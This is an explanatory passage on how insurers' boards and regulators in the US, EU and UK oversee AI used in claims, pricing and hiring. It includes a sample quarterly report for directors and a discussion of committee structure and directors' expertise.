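In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees. The programme should cover pricing, claims and fraud detection, and include tools from suppliers. The NAIC has also developed a questionnaire for examiners, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which states planned to test in 2026. It covers how much AI an insurer uses,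 how the company governs it, which systems carry high risk and what data they use.

A July 2024 circular letter from New York's insurance regulator makes an insurer's board responsible for overseeing the company's use of AI and outside consumer data, while senior managers handle the daily work. The letter concerns underwriting and pricing, so it doesn't directly address models that flag claims.

EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 sets out what national supervisors in the EU should expect of insurers using AI systems that aren't high-risk under the AI Act, a group that includes most claims systems. The insurer's governing body is responsible for how the company uses AI and should know enough about it to understand the risks. This also applies to systems bought from a supplier. Insurers can match their controls to the risk, so a small insurer with one fraud model needs less extensive controls than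 a large group with fifty.

None of the three documents sets a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. An insurer could have the committee, policy and reports the documents call for and still report only the savings to its directors.

Britain also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration, because he hadn't made sure the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The head of claims at a British insurer might face similar questions about a fraud model she bought but never tested.

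The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for the fraud model may not be assigned to either the manager who runs the technology or the one who runs claims. The insurer can avoid this by naming the model's owner in its records and checking that the statements given to regulators match them.

### One page for directors

The table is a sample quarterly report for the insurer in the earlier examples. The full version would show the board's limit and the previous quarter's result beside each figure.

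| | This quarter | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 12,000 of 40,000 renewing customers got a discount | Did the model leave people out because it expected them to stay anyway? |
| Offers | 900 renewing customers paid more than an equivalent new one | Does the law where they live allow this? |
| Claims | The fraud model saved $1.2 million | How much of this was fraud that investigators confirmed? |
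| Claims | Investigators cleared 1,225 of 1,625 flagged claims | How long did these people wait, and did any accept less than we owed? |
| Claims | 9 of 25 appeals succeeded | Did staff look for the same mistakes among people who didn't appeal? |
| Claims | 3 of 149 sampled refusals without an appeal were wrong | How many wrong refusals does that suggest among all 725? |
| Hiring | Nobody read 1,900 of 2,000 applications | What evidence is there that the ranking predicts good work? |
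| Hiring | Recruiters read applications from 56 of 1,000 men and 44 of 1,000 women | Could chance explain the gap, and does it recur? |
| All three | Two tools got a new use | Who approved it, and did anyone test it first? |

The sample of refusals suggests that about 15 of the 725 people who didn't appeal should have been paid, though the number could plausibly be from 3 to about 40. Directors should ask executives to correct the three known mistakes and look for others with the same causes.

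The impact ratio in the hiring figures is 0.79, just below four-fifths, but the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so one quarter's data is weak evidence of a real difference. If the same gap appeared four quarters in a row, the combined result would be about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

Internal audit should compile the page, or at least check it, because the executives who run the systems would otherwise be reporting on themselves. Those executives could still add a note explaining any figure they think is misleading.

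### A new committee or an old one

In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, Henderson and Smith of EY, a firm that advises boards, report that most S&P 500 companies have expanded an existing committee's role, usually the audit committee's, to cover some aspect of technology. A growing share have created a technology committee. Henderson and Smith warn that assigning AI to a single committee can cut the subject off from the board's other discussions.

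A dedicated AI committee would have more time for these systems and might attract directors who understand them. But it could easily spend that time on new products and cybersecurity, while complaints about refused claims went to the risk committee and hiring went to a third committee. An audit committee is used to checking figures that managers want to look good, but it already has a long agenda.

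Wells Fargo's experience suggests that which committee is responsible matters less than what that committee discusses. The bank's risk and audit committees were both broadly responsible for compliance, yet the shareholders alleged that neither had discussed fair lending in 20 months. In *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens*, Gregory recommends assigning each mission-critical risk to a committee and recording this in its charter, agenda and minutes. At most insurers, the existing risk committee could oversee automated decisions. A separate committee makes more sense for a company with dozens of high-risk systems, provided the committee also sees the complaints.

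Gregory also describes a framework from the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. The framework covers AI strategy, spending, risk and directors' technical skills. In it, the association recommends that boards discuss AI at every meeting and get regular briefings from inside and outside experts.

### Whether directors know enough

Critics of board oversight can point out that few directors have worked with AI. Henderson and Smith mention focus groups of more than 50 directors, most of whom rarely or never used AI for board work. EY found that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed between January and November 2025 that their directors had received education or training on AI. The true share may be higher because companies don't have to disclose training, but a disclosed course could have lasted only an hour. In a separate EY analysis, 22% of Fortune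 100 companies listed AI errors or bias as a material risk in their annual reports.

Directors' lack of technical expertise is less of an obstacle to overseeing AI than it seems. Blue Bell's directors didn't need to be microbiologists to ask for the results of safety tests, and an insurer's directors don't need to know how a model works to ask how many honest customers waited over 45 days. Directors do need to know enough statistics to interpret a sample of refusals or a success rate on appeals. An outside adviser can supply much of the other expertise. Katyal, Liepold and colleagues suggested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2020) as an alternative to recruiting an expert director. Having one expert on the board may even weaken oversight if the other directors stop asking questions.

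The lack of time is harder to solve. Each quarter, a committee can discuss one page on each of three or four systems, but a large insurer may have 200, so directors will see only the ones that executives rank as high risk. A new use can make a low-ranked tool risky, as happened with the paperwork score. Internal audit should therefore re-check a random sample of low-ranked tools each year and tell the committee about any that have changed.
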